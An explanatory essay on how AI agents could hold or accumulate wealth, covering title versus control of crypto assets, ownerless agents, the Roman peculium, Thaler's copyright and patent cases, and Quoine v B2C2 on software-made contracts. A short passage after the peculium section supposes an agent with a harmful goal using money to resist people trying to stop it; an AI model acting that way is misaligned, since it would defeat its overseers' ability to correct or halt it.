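# AI agents and property: how autonomous systems could accumulate wealth through works, contracts, accounts and companies

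## What ownership requires, and how an AI agent can hold wealth without it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a program that runs code. Some agents now buy and sell, pay for computing power and collect fees for work. Property law developed around human beings and the organisations they form, and it has no settled way to treat software that does these things. Whether assets could build up around such agents, and who would own those assets, are questions of property law, company law and AI safety.

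Suppose a small design firm sets up an agent to sell logos online, and after a year the agent has earned 10,000 dollars. The firm is the agent's operator, meaning the person or company that deploys the agent and can normally change or stop it. Usually, customers will have paid into the firm's bank account, so the firm owns the money and can spend it. But if they paid in cryptocurrency, and only the agent's software can use the secret key that moves the coins, the firm may own 10,000 dollars that it cannot spend. If the firm has since closed down, the agent may go on spending money that has no obvious owner.

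### Who can own property

Only a legal person can own anything. A legal person is anyone or anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, which includes human beings (natural persons) and juristic persons such as companies, charities and city governments. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle that commonly includes the power to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The bundle varies between kinds of legal person; a company, for example, can own a factory but cannot marry. Legal systems have also given some form of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so the concept itself does not rule out software.

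Being human has not always been enough to own property either. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014) point out in *Incomplete Organizations* that individuals can own things and bind themselves by contract only where the law recognises those powers. In ancient Rome it often did not, and the oldest living man in the male line formally owned the family's property, including what his adult sons acquired.

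*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons able to own or transfer assets. So the logo-selling agent cannot own the 10,000 dollars, be a party to the sales it negotiates, or be sued by a customer who wants a refund. It also cannot open a bank account for itself. *The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent has no access to ordinary financial services without a legal entity to sponsor it. The paper proposes giving agents financial infrastructure on blockchains (transaction records shared and kept in sync by many computers).

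### Title and control

Title is ownership that a court will recognise and enforce. Control is the practical power to use or transfer an asset, whoever holds title to it. The two are often held by different people. A company treasurer controls money that belongs to the company, and a thief who steals that money controls it for a while without owning it.

The gap is fairly easy to close with a bank account, because the bank can freeze the account or reverse a payment on a court's order. A cryptocurrency wallet, the software that holds the secret key, may have no such intermediary behind it. Digital assets also cannot be physically possessed, and the Law Commission chose control as the closest equivalent to possession, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets*. The UKJT's *Report on Control of Digital Assets*, from an expert panel chaired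 by a judge, gives guidance on how people control these assets in practice, to help identify the owner. Under this approach, control is evidence of title but cannot replace it.

The *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026*, in force since 1 July 2026, has the most explicit rule. A person who can initiate a transfer of a digital asset has control of it, and is presumed to own it unless someone shows otherwise. A buyer who acquires the asset in good faith and for value becomes its owner even if the seller did not own it.

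All three rules refer to a "person", which an AI agent is not. If the design firm can also access the key, the presumption of ownership favours the firm. If only the agent can, the presumption seems to apply to nobody, though the firm could still prove its title some other way. The good-faith rule has a similar gap, since it protects someone who received the asset from a "person" who transferred control. A court might well treat the agent's transfer as its operator's act, but it is less clear what the court would do if no operator can be identified.

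### What a company adds

A company is a legal person, so it can hold title in its own name. Its assets are also legally separate from those of its owners, which generally protects each side's assets from the other's creditors.

If a founder puts 10,000 dollars into a company and the company then owes a supplier 30,000, the supplier can take the company's 10,000 but not the founder's house or savings. Under this rule, called limited liability, owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, though courts make exceptions. If the founder personally owes 50,000 on credit cards, the card issuer can take over the founder's shares, but the company's own creditors still have first claim on the company's cash.

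In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue that protecting a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors is essential and that limited liability is distinctly secondary, because nobody could create the first protection by contract. Each owner would have to persuade every present and future personal lender to let the firm's creditors be paid first from the firm's assets, and an owner close to bankruptcy would be tempted to leave out that clause just when it mattered. A legal rule binds all these lenders at once. The result is a pool of assets that outsiders can rely on and a manager with authority to commit it.

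The manager's role is the one software might fill. But a company's legal separation from its owners comes with duties that presuppose identifiable people. The Law Commission notes that an English company must register with the state, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts.

### Four ways wealth could gather around an agent

Assets could build up in the operator's name, in a company the agent runs, under the agent's control with no clear owner, or in the agent's own name. These four arrangements would have quite different consequences for anyone the agent owes money.

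The wealth an AI agent handles is usually held in its operator's name. *Delegation Rights* (2026) explains that an agent working inside someone's account draws its authority from the account holder, but treats it as unsettled whether account holders may insist on using an automated agent when a platform objects. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would apply the doctrine of accession to what the agent produces. Under this doctrine, the owner of a thing also owns what comes out of it, as the owner of a cow owns the calf. Title is therefore fairly clear, and the operator owes the debts. Responsibility for harm is less clear. Different firms may supply the training data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it, and the Law Commission finds it unclear which of them owes a duty of care to a person the system injures.

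A company run by an AI agent can hold title to the wealth and owe the debts while the agent makes the decisions. The people behind the company risk only what they put in. The Law Commission worries that giving AI systems legal personality would turn them into "liability shields" for developers, but a thinly funded, agent-run company could offer much the same protection without any new law. This arrangement, at least in its usual form, still involves humans. *The Agent Economy* criticizes the use of shell companies or trusts because it leaves agents dependent on human directors or beneficiaries.

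In the strangest case, an agent controls wealth that has no clear owner. Fagan's example is a newsletter program that gathers articles, signs up subscribers, collects fees and pays its own bills. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the program would keep running. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that when agents create other agents unprompted, nobody owns the new ones. An ownerless tax-filing service whose income the state cannot trace, for example, could undercut a rival that pays tax. People would then have a motive to disown their software while continuing to use its services.

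Proposals for dealing with such agents differ. Fagan thinks existing property law is nearly sufficient. Software on a server that one person uses exclusively should go to that person. Software on rented cloud machines should go to whoever first gets decrypted access and takes custody, with a bounty if the prize is too small to attract anyone. This rule would also reward people for breaking into agents whose owners are merely inactive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes that an agent cut off from its principal should lose its credentials when they expire, after which every system in the scheme would refuse to deal with it. This works only where systems join the scheme. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative piece about agents whose principals have died, imagines a rule that every agent must have a human owner, but the underlying technology is built so that nobody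 can enforce it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats dead or hidden owners as a reason to give agents some default legal status, so that people can sue the agent itself.

That last suggestion leads to wealth in the agent's own name, which would need a change in the law that some scholars favour. The Law Commission takes no side. It lists reasons for the change, such as filling gaps in liability, and reasons against it, such as the difficulty of ensuring that an AI system holds funds a claimant could reach. Brown (2020) expects any change to come in stages. AI would be treated first as a tool and then as a recognised agent, and it would control digital assets before it gained a general right to own them. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and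 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

### The Roman peculium

People controlled property they did not own long before software existed. Enslaved people in Rome were themselves property and could own nothing, and as SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* notes, nobody could enforce an agreement against them. Yet prosperous Roman families, who thought trade demeaning, had enslaved people run much of their business through the peculium, a fund that an enslaved person managed and the master owned.

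The rules survive in the Digest, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing that Scott translated in *The Digest or Pandects* (1932). A peculium could include land, goods, debts owed by outsiders, and other enslaved people with funds of their own. If the master expressly granted "free administration", the manager could trade without asking permission for each deal. The master could enlarge the fund, shrink it or take it all back. Anything the manager held without the master's knowledge was not part of the fund. Hansmann and colleagues report that some masters promised freedom to a manager who made the fund grow by a set amount.

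At first the master risked very little, because only the parties to a contract were liable for it. Outsiders became reluctant to deal with other people's slaves. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe how Roman magistrates responded over time by creating six legal remedies against masters. A master who had put the manager in charge of a shop or a ship, or had ordered a particular deal, was liable without limit for business within that authority. A master who had only left a peculium in the manager's hands was liable up to its value, plus any benefit he had drawn from it.

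Even that sum could shrink. If a fund was worth 100 gold pieces and its manager owed 40 to the master and 90 to a wine merchant, the master deducted his own 40 first, on the theory that he would have been quicker to collect. That left 60 for the merchant. If the master had known about the trading, a further remedy put the two claims on an equal footing, and the merchant's share rose to about 69. The master's personal creditors could probably claim against the fund on equal terms with the merchant too, though the evidence is thin. If so, the peculium gave the master something like a company's limited liability but did not protect the fund from his personal creditors.

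A peculium was wealth in the master's name with a cap on the master's debts. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a similar "digital peculium", a fixed sum that would back an AI agent's deals. Heine and Quintavalla like the idea but warn against taking the peculium out of context, since Roman law also made masters liable without limit when they had given explicit authority. The Digest even covers a manager with no current master. If the master had died and no heir had yet accepted the estate, people who contracted with the manager could still claim on the fund.

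The most basic problem with the analogy to software is that enslaved managers were people, who could think and suffer and who wanted their freedom. The promise of freedom gave them a reason to look after the fund, and nobody can assume that an AI agent responds to a reward of that kind. Heine and Quintavalla also observed in 2023 that people could do far more than any AI system could on its own, though that gap has since narrowed. A Roman manager was also one identifiable person, whereas an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent, and it is not obvious whether they would share one fund or each have their own. Perhaps most important here, the master's power to take the peculium back was part of what made it a peculium, and an operator who has lost the only key to a wallet cannot take back what it holds.

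Wealth controlled by an AI agent might be a safety concern because money buys computing power, services and human help, which agents with very different goals could all find useful. An agent with a harmful goal could use the money to resist the people trying to stop it, no matter who legally owned it.

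## Stephen Thaler's court cases: who owns what an AI creates

An AI agent can earn money by making things that people pay for, such as pictures, songs, software or product designs. A copyright is the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a creative work, and a patent is the exclusive right to make and sell an invention for a limited time. The owner of either can license it, sell it or borrow against it, and so can raise money beyond the first sale. If nobody owns the rights to an agent's songs, the agent can still sell them, but anyone else can copy and sell them too.

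Many of the leading rulings come from cases brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri who builds neural networks. He has asked patent and copyright offices and courts in many countries to name his systems as the authors or inventors of what they produce, and to name him, rather than the systems, as the owner. His position was close to the cow-and-calf rule of accession that Fagan would apply to agents.

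### The picture

On 19 May 2019 Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the work autonomously. A refusal to register has consequences because, although American copyright arises as soon as an author creates a work, domestic authors generally have to register before they can sue a copier.

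The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, each time agreeing that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but disputing the rule that required it. His concession made the case a clear test of that rule, but it later prevented him from using his best fallback argument.

A federal trial court sided with the Office in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously affirmed that decision on 18 March 2025. The appeal ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), is based on the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act never defines the word "author", so the judges looked at its other provisions that apply to authors.

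The judges began with ownership. A copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, so they reasoned that something unable to own property cannot be an author under the Act. The term of protection normally runs for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life to measure. The Copyright Office keeps records of authors' deaths, and if it has none for an author, the Act presumes that the author is dead once 95 years have passed since publication or 120 since creation. The Act also lets an author's widow, widower, children or grandchildren take back rights that the author had transferred, but a machine has no family. A transfer of copyright requires a document signed by the owner, which a machine lacks the legal capacity to sign. On that reasoning, even if the Creativity Machine had owned the picture, it could not have passed it to Thaler.

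The court also made the smaller points that the Act refers to authors' nationality and domicile, and that it requires joint authors to intend that their contributions merge into one work. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who may maintain and repair them.

The judges were careful not to turn any of this into a checklist. Plenty of authors have no children. Married women in nineteenth-century America wrote books that qualified for copyright although the law forbade them to own the copyrights. The argument rests on the provisions taken together, so a legislature that let AI systems own property would remove one of the court's reasons and leave the others standing. (Ohio's House Bill 469 goes the other way, with a clause that denies AI systems intellectual property.)

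The historical record also supported this conclusion. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and an expert commission that Congress set up in 1974 concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs. The court used this description as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, so it matters little for that purpose that the description poorly fits an agent that decides for itself what to compose.

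Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage people from building and running creative systems. The court answered that people can still claim copyright in what they make with AI's help, and that machines do not respond to economic incentives. The second point is already weaker, because an agent told to maximise income will drop songs that do not sell and make more of those that do. That is a kind of response to incentives, though the agent gains nothing by it. The judges anticipated something like this when they mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and they left questions about such machines to Congress and the Copyright Office.

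### Employer or maker

American law allows a company to count as an author. If a staff illustrator at a toy company draws a bear for work, the company is "considered the author" and owns the copyright from the start. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, and that authors need not be human because companies can be authors.

The Copyright Office's Review Board replied that Thaler had no contract with the machine. The trial court held that the work-made-for-hire rule presupposes a copyright for the employer to claim, and this picture never had one. The D.C. Circuit relied on the word "considered". Congress wrote that the law considers employers authors, not that they are authors. This wording lets the rights in a human's work pass to the employer instantly, but a human still has to create the work.

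Beyond Thaler's own case, this means that a company whose only worker is software gets no American copyright through the employment rule, though it can own copyrights it buys from people.

Thaler's more promising argument was that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. A photographer is the author of a photograph even though the camera forms the image, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 in a case the Copyright Office cited when it refused to register his picture. But Thaler first raised this argument in the trial court, after repeatedly telling the Office that the picture had no human author in the traditional sense, and the court held that he had waived it. He disputed that in only one sentence of his opening brief on appeal, which the D.C. Circuit found too little to preserve the argument. The case therefore left open whether a person who makes and uses an AI can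 be the author of its output, which Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* describes as the crucial question.

### What the Supreme Court left alone

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an AI system's output can be copyrighted without a direct, traditional contribution from a human author. The Solicitor General, who represents the government, urged the Court not to take the case. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), outside groups on both sides of the debate wanted the law clarified. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Court refused the case without comment on 2 March 2026.

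Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) points out that the Court's refusal to hear the case leaves the D.C. Circuit's opinion standing without endorsing it. Other appeals courts could in principle disagree, though the one that covers Chicago had already held that authors must be human, and the one that covers California had rejected a copyright claim on behalf of a monkey.

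A constitutional question also remains open. The Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", and the Copyright Office argued that this word by itself means human beings. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether it does, and the Supreme Court has not addressed the question. If the Office is right, Congress could not amend the Copyright Act to protect works made by a machine alone, at least not under that clause.

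Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeal ruling, welcomes the human-author requirement but expects it to have little practical effect, since people who use AI as an aid can still get protection. That prediction seems right for an illustrator who uses an image generator, but less convincing for an agent that runs for a year without anybody making a creative decision.

### DABUS and the patent cases

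Thaler's patent campaign concerned a system called DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", which he said had devised two inventions unaided. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Supreme Court rules that AI system cannot be named as inventor* describes them as a new kind of food or drink container and a new kind of light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. Thaler sought patents in 18 jurisdictions, and South Africa's was the only clear grant, according to ThePrint. That grant carries little weight because the South African office checked only the paperwork, not whether the application deserved a patent.

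The American patent case required less statutory interpretation than the copyright case. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Supreme Court had already read that word as ordinarily meaning a human being. The Act also requires inventors to swear an oath. Thaler had sworn one on DABUS's behalf and filed a document purporting to assign DABUS's rights to himself. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a natural person. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Circuit Rules That Under the Patent Act an Inventor Must Be* (2022) notes the questions the court left open, including whether an AI system can contribute to the conception of an invention.

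The British case dealt with ownership in more detail. Thaler stated on his forms that he was not the inventor, and he claimed the patents because he owned DABUS. The UK Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Under the Patents Act 1977, a patent can go to the inventor, to someone with a better legal right to the invention (such as an employer), or to a successor of either, and Thaler was none of these.

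Thaler then relied on accession, the doctrine that gives a farmer the calves his cows bear, to claim the inventions as the fruits of his machine. Conventus Law explains that the judges rejected this argument because it still supplied no inventor, and rights under the Act start with an inventor. They also held that accession does not apply to inventions because, unlike calves, they are not tangible property, as Mathys & Squire (2023) report. Fieldfisher's *Supreme Court rules that an AI machine is not an inventor* reports that owning an AI machine gives no right to patents on what the machine creates.

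This complicates Fagan's proposal, because nearly everything an agent produces is intangible. A court might still distinguish an invention, which many people can use at once, from a unit of cryptocurrency, which only one person can spend. The British ruling is about patents and does not settle whether that distinction matters.

Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had named himself as the inventor and presented DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Much may therefore depend on what the applicant writes on the form, although a patent that names someone who did not devise the invention is open to challenge.

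India's patent office also rejected the DABUS application in 2026. It decided that an inventor must be a person who can hold and transfer rights, and that Thaler's ownership of the system was not enough, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026).

In November 2025, the US patent office issued new guidance on inventions made with AI's help. It withdrew its February 2024 approach, which used the test for joint human inventors to decide whether someone using AI had contributed enough to count as an inventor. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of whether a human conceived the invention, meaning formed a definite and complete idea of it. An engineer who works towards a design with an AI model can probably meet that test, but an operator who finds that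 an agent has finished a design overnight would have a much harder time.

### How much human work is enough

Copyright law also has to determine how much a person must contribute. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, concluded that existing law was adequate. People can own what they contribute: their own text or drawings that remain visible in the output, creative changes they make afterwards, and their selection and arrangement of the pieces. Prompts alone do not qualify with the tools generally available at the time, because the user describes what they want and the system determines how to express it. The Office had already applied this approach to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, refusing to protect the AI-generated images but accepting the author's text and her arrangement of the pages.

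Jason Allen is challenging this position in a federal court in Colorado. He gave the image generator Midjourney more than 600 prompts to produce *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place for digital art at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He did not mention the AI when he applied for registration, but the Office knew about the picture from publicity about the prize and asked him to exclude the Midjourney-generated parts from his claim. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that he refused and that the Office then denied registration.

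Allen says the Office used the wrong legal standard. The U.S. Copyright Office responded in January 2026 with *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Mondaq's summary, it argues that prompts are ideas or instructions, that Midjourney determined the final expression, and that time and effort are no substitute for human creation. Allen could have registered only his later edits. He filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, and the case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. Unlike Thaler, Allen claims to be the author himself, so his case could produce a ruling on human users, which Thaler's did not.

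Chinese courts have been more willing to recognize a human author. *Li v. Liu* (2023), decided by the Beijing Internet Court, concerned a portrait of a young woman that Li had made with the image model Stable Diffusion. Liu had used it without permission to illustrate a poem online. Li had chosen about 150 prompt terms, many of them for things to leave out, and then adjusted the settings until the picture looked right. The court found that these choices showed enough intellectual effort to make Li the author, and awarded Li 500 yuan (about 70 dollars). It also said that the AI model could not be an author. Allen's 600 prompts would probably count as enough effort under this reasoning.

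Later Chinese rulings have depended on whether claimants could prove how they made the work. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a half-heart floating on water, whose maker could show how he had reworked it in Midjourney and Photoshop. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer could not document or repeat the steps used to make them. The Beijing Internet Court ruled similarly that year against a claimant who offered only a reconstruction made afterwards. These cases are little help to the operator of an autonomous agent, because even if the logs recorded every step, they would show the agent's steps rather than the operator's.

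### Laws that supply an author

The United Kingdom has a rule for "computer-generated" works, which have no human author. Since 1988, its copyright statute has treated the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating such a work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years. The Artificial Inventor Project, a site run by Thaler's lawyers, fairly calls this a legal fiction. The law names a human or a company as the author so that someone holds the right.

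It is not always obvious who made the arrangements. In the best-known decision, *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), which concerned the images in an arcade pool game, the judge held that the man who designed the game and wrote its program had made them, not the player whose shots produced each image. With an agent, the candidates would include the company that trained the underlying model and the operator who set the agent to work. It is also unclear how a work with no human author can be "original", if originality means that the work is its author's own intellectual creation. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government proposed to repeal the provision unless it saw evidence that the protection was useful. The approach was still part of UK law in September 2026, judging by how Thaler's lawyer describes it in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works* (Abbott,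 2026).

India has a similar rule, and Thaler tested it with the same picture. This time he named DABUS, not the Creativity Machine, as the author. He also said much more about his own part. He had taken the photographs that the system learned from, chosen its thesaurus entries and English sentences, and written short descriptions that linked the words to the images. The system then produced the picture without a prompt.

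In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, the Registrar found the picture original enough for copyright. He held that DABUS could not be the author because it was not a legal person, but that Thaler could be, as the person who had caused the work to be created. However, Thaler could not name the machine as author and himself as owner. Under the Indian statute the author is the first owner, so if DABUS were the author, Thaler would have needed a signed document or a specific exception to acquire the copyright, and he had neither. The Registrar wrote that owning a computer or a program does not in itself give anyone the copyright in everything it produces.

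The application still failed. Abbott attributes this to a procedural issue and says Thaler's side had offered to name him as the author while explaining that AI had generated the work. According to the order, the offer was conditional on official recognition for DABUS, and Thaler turned down a chance to simply correct the form. His side plans to appeal.

The Registrar's test might be harder for an agent's operator to pass than the result suggests. He required a real connection between the person and the particular work, and said that having a human somewhere behind an autonomous process was not enough. Thaler had chosen the photographs and started the process, whereas an operator who told an agent only to "make money" would have a much weaker claim to any one picture or song.

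### A thousand songs

Suppose a small company gives an agent a music generator, an online shop and that one instruction. In a year the agent makes 1,000 songs, with no person involved in the words, the tunes or the recordings. They bring in 20,000 dollars. Streaming services pay 9,000 of it, downloads at 2 dollars each bring in 6,000, and 50 small businesses pay 100 dollars apiece for a jingle on request. (All the amounts are invented.)

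In the United States, a rival can buy one copy of every song for $2,000 and resell them at half price. He can also stream them, use them in advertisements or change the words. The company cannot sue him for copyright infringement, and it cannot truthfully send platforms the standard takedown notice, which must come from a copyright owner or someone acting for one. The rival does not own the songs either, so a third seller can undercut him. But he may not mislead buyers by using the company's brand, or break into its accounts to get unreleased songs. If a song copies a human songwriter's tune, he and the company may both be infringing that songwriter's copyright.

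If the rival takes half the streaming income and two thirds of the download income, the company is left with 4,500 dollars from streaming, 2,000 from downloads and 5,000 from jingles, or 11,500 in all. The jingle income does not fall because those customers pay for music that does not exist yet, although none of them can stop a competitor from using the same jingle. Streaming services pay under contracts, so payments can continue without a copyright. But distributors usually make uploaders promise that they hold the necessary rights, and the company may be breaking that promise. It would also miss out on most public performance royalties. ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American societies that collect these royalties, announced in October 2025 that they would register songs partly generated by AI but not songs generated entirely by it.

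The company keeps the 20,000 dollars it has already earned, because its title to the money does not depend on title to the songs. The larger loss is in the catalogue's value as an asset. If investors would pay ten times the yearly income for a protected catalogue, this one would have sold for 200,000 dollars with copyright. Without it, they would be paying for little more than the brand and the customer list. An agent can partly make up for this by releasing new songs faster than rivals copy the old ones, although rivals can use agents too.

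A rival that copied the songs would be in a worse position in London than in New York. Under the current UK rule, the company could claim copyright in the words and tunes as the person who arranged for their creation. It would probably also own a separate copyright in the recordings, which does not depend on originality. That copyright would survive a repeal of the rule, so the rival could then re-record the tunes but not sell the original recordings.

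Secrecy does little for a song, which earns nothing until people hear it. But trade secret law can protect the company's prompts, sales data and unreleased songs, because it does not require a human author, only that the company take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Secrecy works better for inventions. If an agent finds a cheaper way to make glue, its operator can sell the glue for years without revealing the process, though a competitor who works out the process independently is free to use it.

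The company could also ban copying in its terms of sale. American courts disagree on how far such bans can be enforced. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeal court in Chicago enforced one against a man who had bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, even though the court assumed that the listings had no copyright. In 2022, an appeal court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying transcriptions, because federal copyright law overrode the contract claim. Even where the terms hold, they bind only the customers who agreed to them, not a friend who gets the files from a customer.

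A human contributor would change more. If a lyricist writes the words to 100 of the songs, those words have copyright, and the rival has to remove them or not copy those songs. The lyricist owns the words unless she is an employee of the company or transfers them in writing. An editor who picks 12 of the other songs and puts them in a creative order may have a thin copyright in the selection, which would not stop anyone from copying a single track. The company would also have to tell the Copyright Office which parts the agent had made, since knowingly giving false information can undo a registration. At half an hour a song, a human contribution to all 1,000 would take 500 hours. At 30 dollars an hour, that would cost 15,000 of the 20,000 dollars the songs brought in.

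## Quoine v B2C2: contracts and accounts operated by software

The company with 1,000 unprotected songs kept some of its income because streaming services and jingle buyers had agreed to pay it. An AI agent can make agreements like these in seconds, without anyone reading them. Judges ruled on unread contracts between programs before language models could negotiate. One of the most detailed judgments, from Singapore, concerns two trading programs that exchanged cryptocurrency one night in April 2017 at about 250 times the market price.

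### Thirteen trades

Quoine ran an exchange where customers could trade one cryptocurrency for another, including ether for bitcoin. It was also the main trader there, making around 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. Its Quoter Program placed Quoine's orders at prices copied from other exchanges. B2C2, an English trading firm, used software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. It calculated B2C2's prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange.

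Boonen gave the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold, so that it would not stall when there were too few orders to work from. He had started with "a very high number" and lowered it to 50 before settling on 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter Program, which lost its connection to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The alert for such faults was switched off. Over six days the number of remaining orders fell. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the few odd orders left that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

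B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin, then worth close to 4 million US dollars. At the market rate, the ether was worth some 12 bitcoin. Pulsar, one of the borrowers, owned about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software had spent roughly 3,000 on its behalf.

Boonen saw the trades in the morning and emailed Quoine at 6.15 about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled all 13 trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

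### Looking for someone who knew

Chief Justice Menon (2020), writing for four of the five appeal judges in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, readily found a contract. Both sides had chosen to trade through software and to accept what it did within its programmed limits, so the contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though no human knew about the contract or its price.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. If a buyer offers 1,000 dollars a kilo when he plainly means 1,000 a tonne, a seller who notices the error cannot enforce the contract. The strict version of this rule in Singapore law covers sellers who actually know of the mistake, and a more flexible version covers sellers who ought to know and who behave unconscionably. Both require a court to consider what the seller knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened around midnight.

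The majority therefore considered the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so that night it did what Boonen had built it to do. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set the price to profit from such mistakes. They would also have counted anything that he, or anyone else running the program, learned before the trades. Otherwise, an owner could discover a fault and let the software keep exploiting it.

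The trial judge accepted that Boonen chose the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual markets, and that he had not thought in detail about how someone might come to accept it. The appeal judges saw no reason to disagree, and called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. They also held that the borrowers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because assuming that the exchange would work properly is a mistake about the circumstances of a contract, not its terms.

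B2C2 lost its argument that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, which would have meant that Quoine's other creditors could not claim it. This affects anyone whose software keeps a balance with an exchange. Quoine's chief technical officer had testified that customers' balances were entries in a database, which did not have to match the coins in storage. Menon compared this to a bank, which owes its depositors money but does not set aside particular banknotes for them. B2C2 had a claim against Quoine for breach of contract, but no title to any coins. The trial judge had also declined to order Quoine to hand over bitcoin, whose price had risen steeply by then, and had left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

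### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the appeal, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority's test required programmers to foresee the particular fault that would later trigger a price, which no programmer can do. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the state of the market that night would have made of the trades. Boonen had more or less answered that question in his email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to accept the results of an obvious breakdown. He preferred the flexible version of the rule because it would let a court refuse to undo a trade if, for example, B2C2's software had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

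The majority replied that the parties had given up any final check of the terms when they chose to trade this way. That is a fair answer for professional traders, who can write their own safeguards, but a less convincing one for a family that uses a shopping agent. Quoine had tried to add a safeguard by posting a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not told customers clearly enough for the notice to become part of the contract.

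Mance's test would also be easier to apply to the AI agents of 2026. The majority could infer what Boonen had in mind from the program's behaviour only because the program was deterministic. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same request. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the deal, and an operator who typed "get good prices" knows little more. If the agent's log contained the line "this seller has misplaced a decimal point", it would be odd to conclude that nobody on the buyer's side knew about the mistake. Yet the majority's approach does not obviously account for knowledge that exists only in the software.

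### Contracts that nobody reads

American legislatures accepted that software could form contracts long before the Singapore case. Every state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' model statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters' example was a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and arranges shipment.

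They regarded an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened. But a "transaction" under the Act requires at least two persons. The Act's list of persons ends with "any other legal or commercial entity", which seems to cover an AI system only if some other law has already made it an entity.

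The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts in interstate and foreign commerce from being denied legal effect solely because electronic agents made them, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain how to identify that person.

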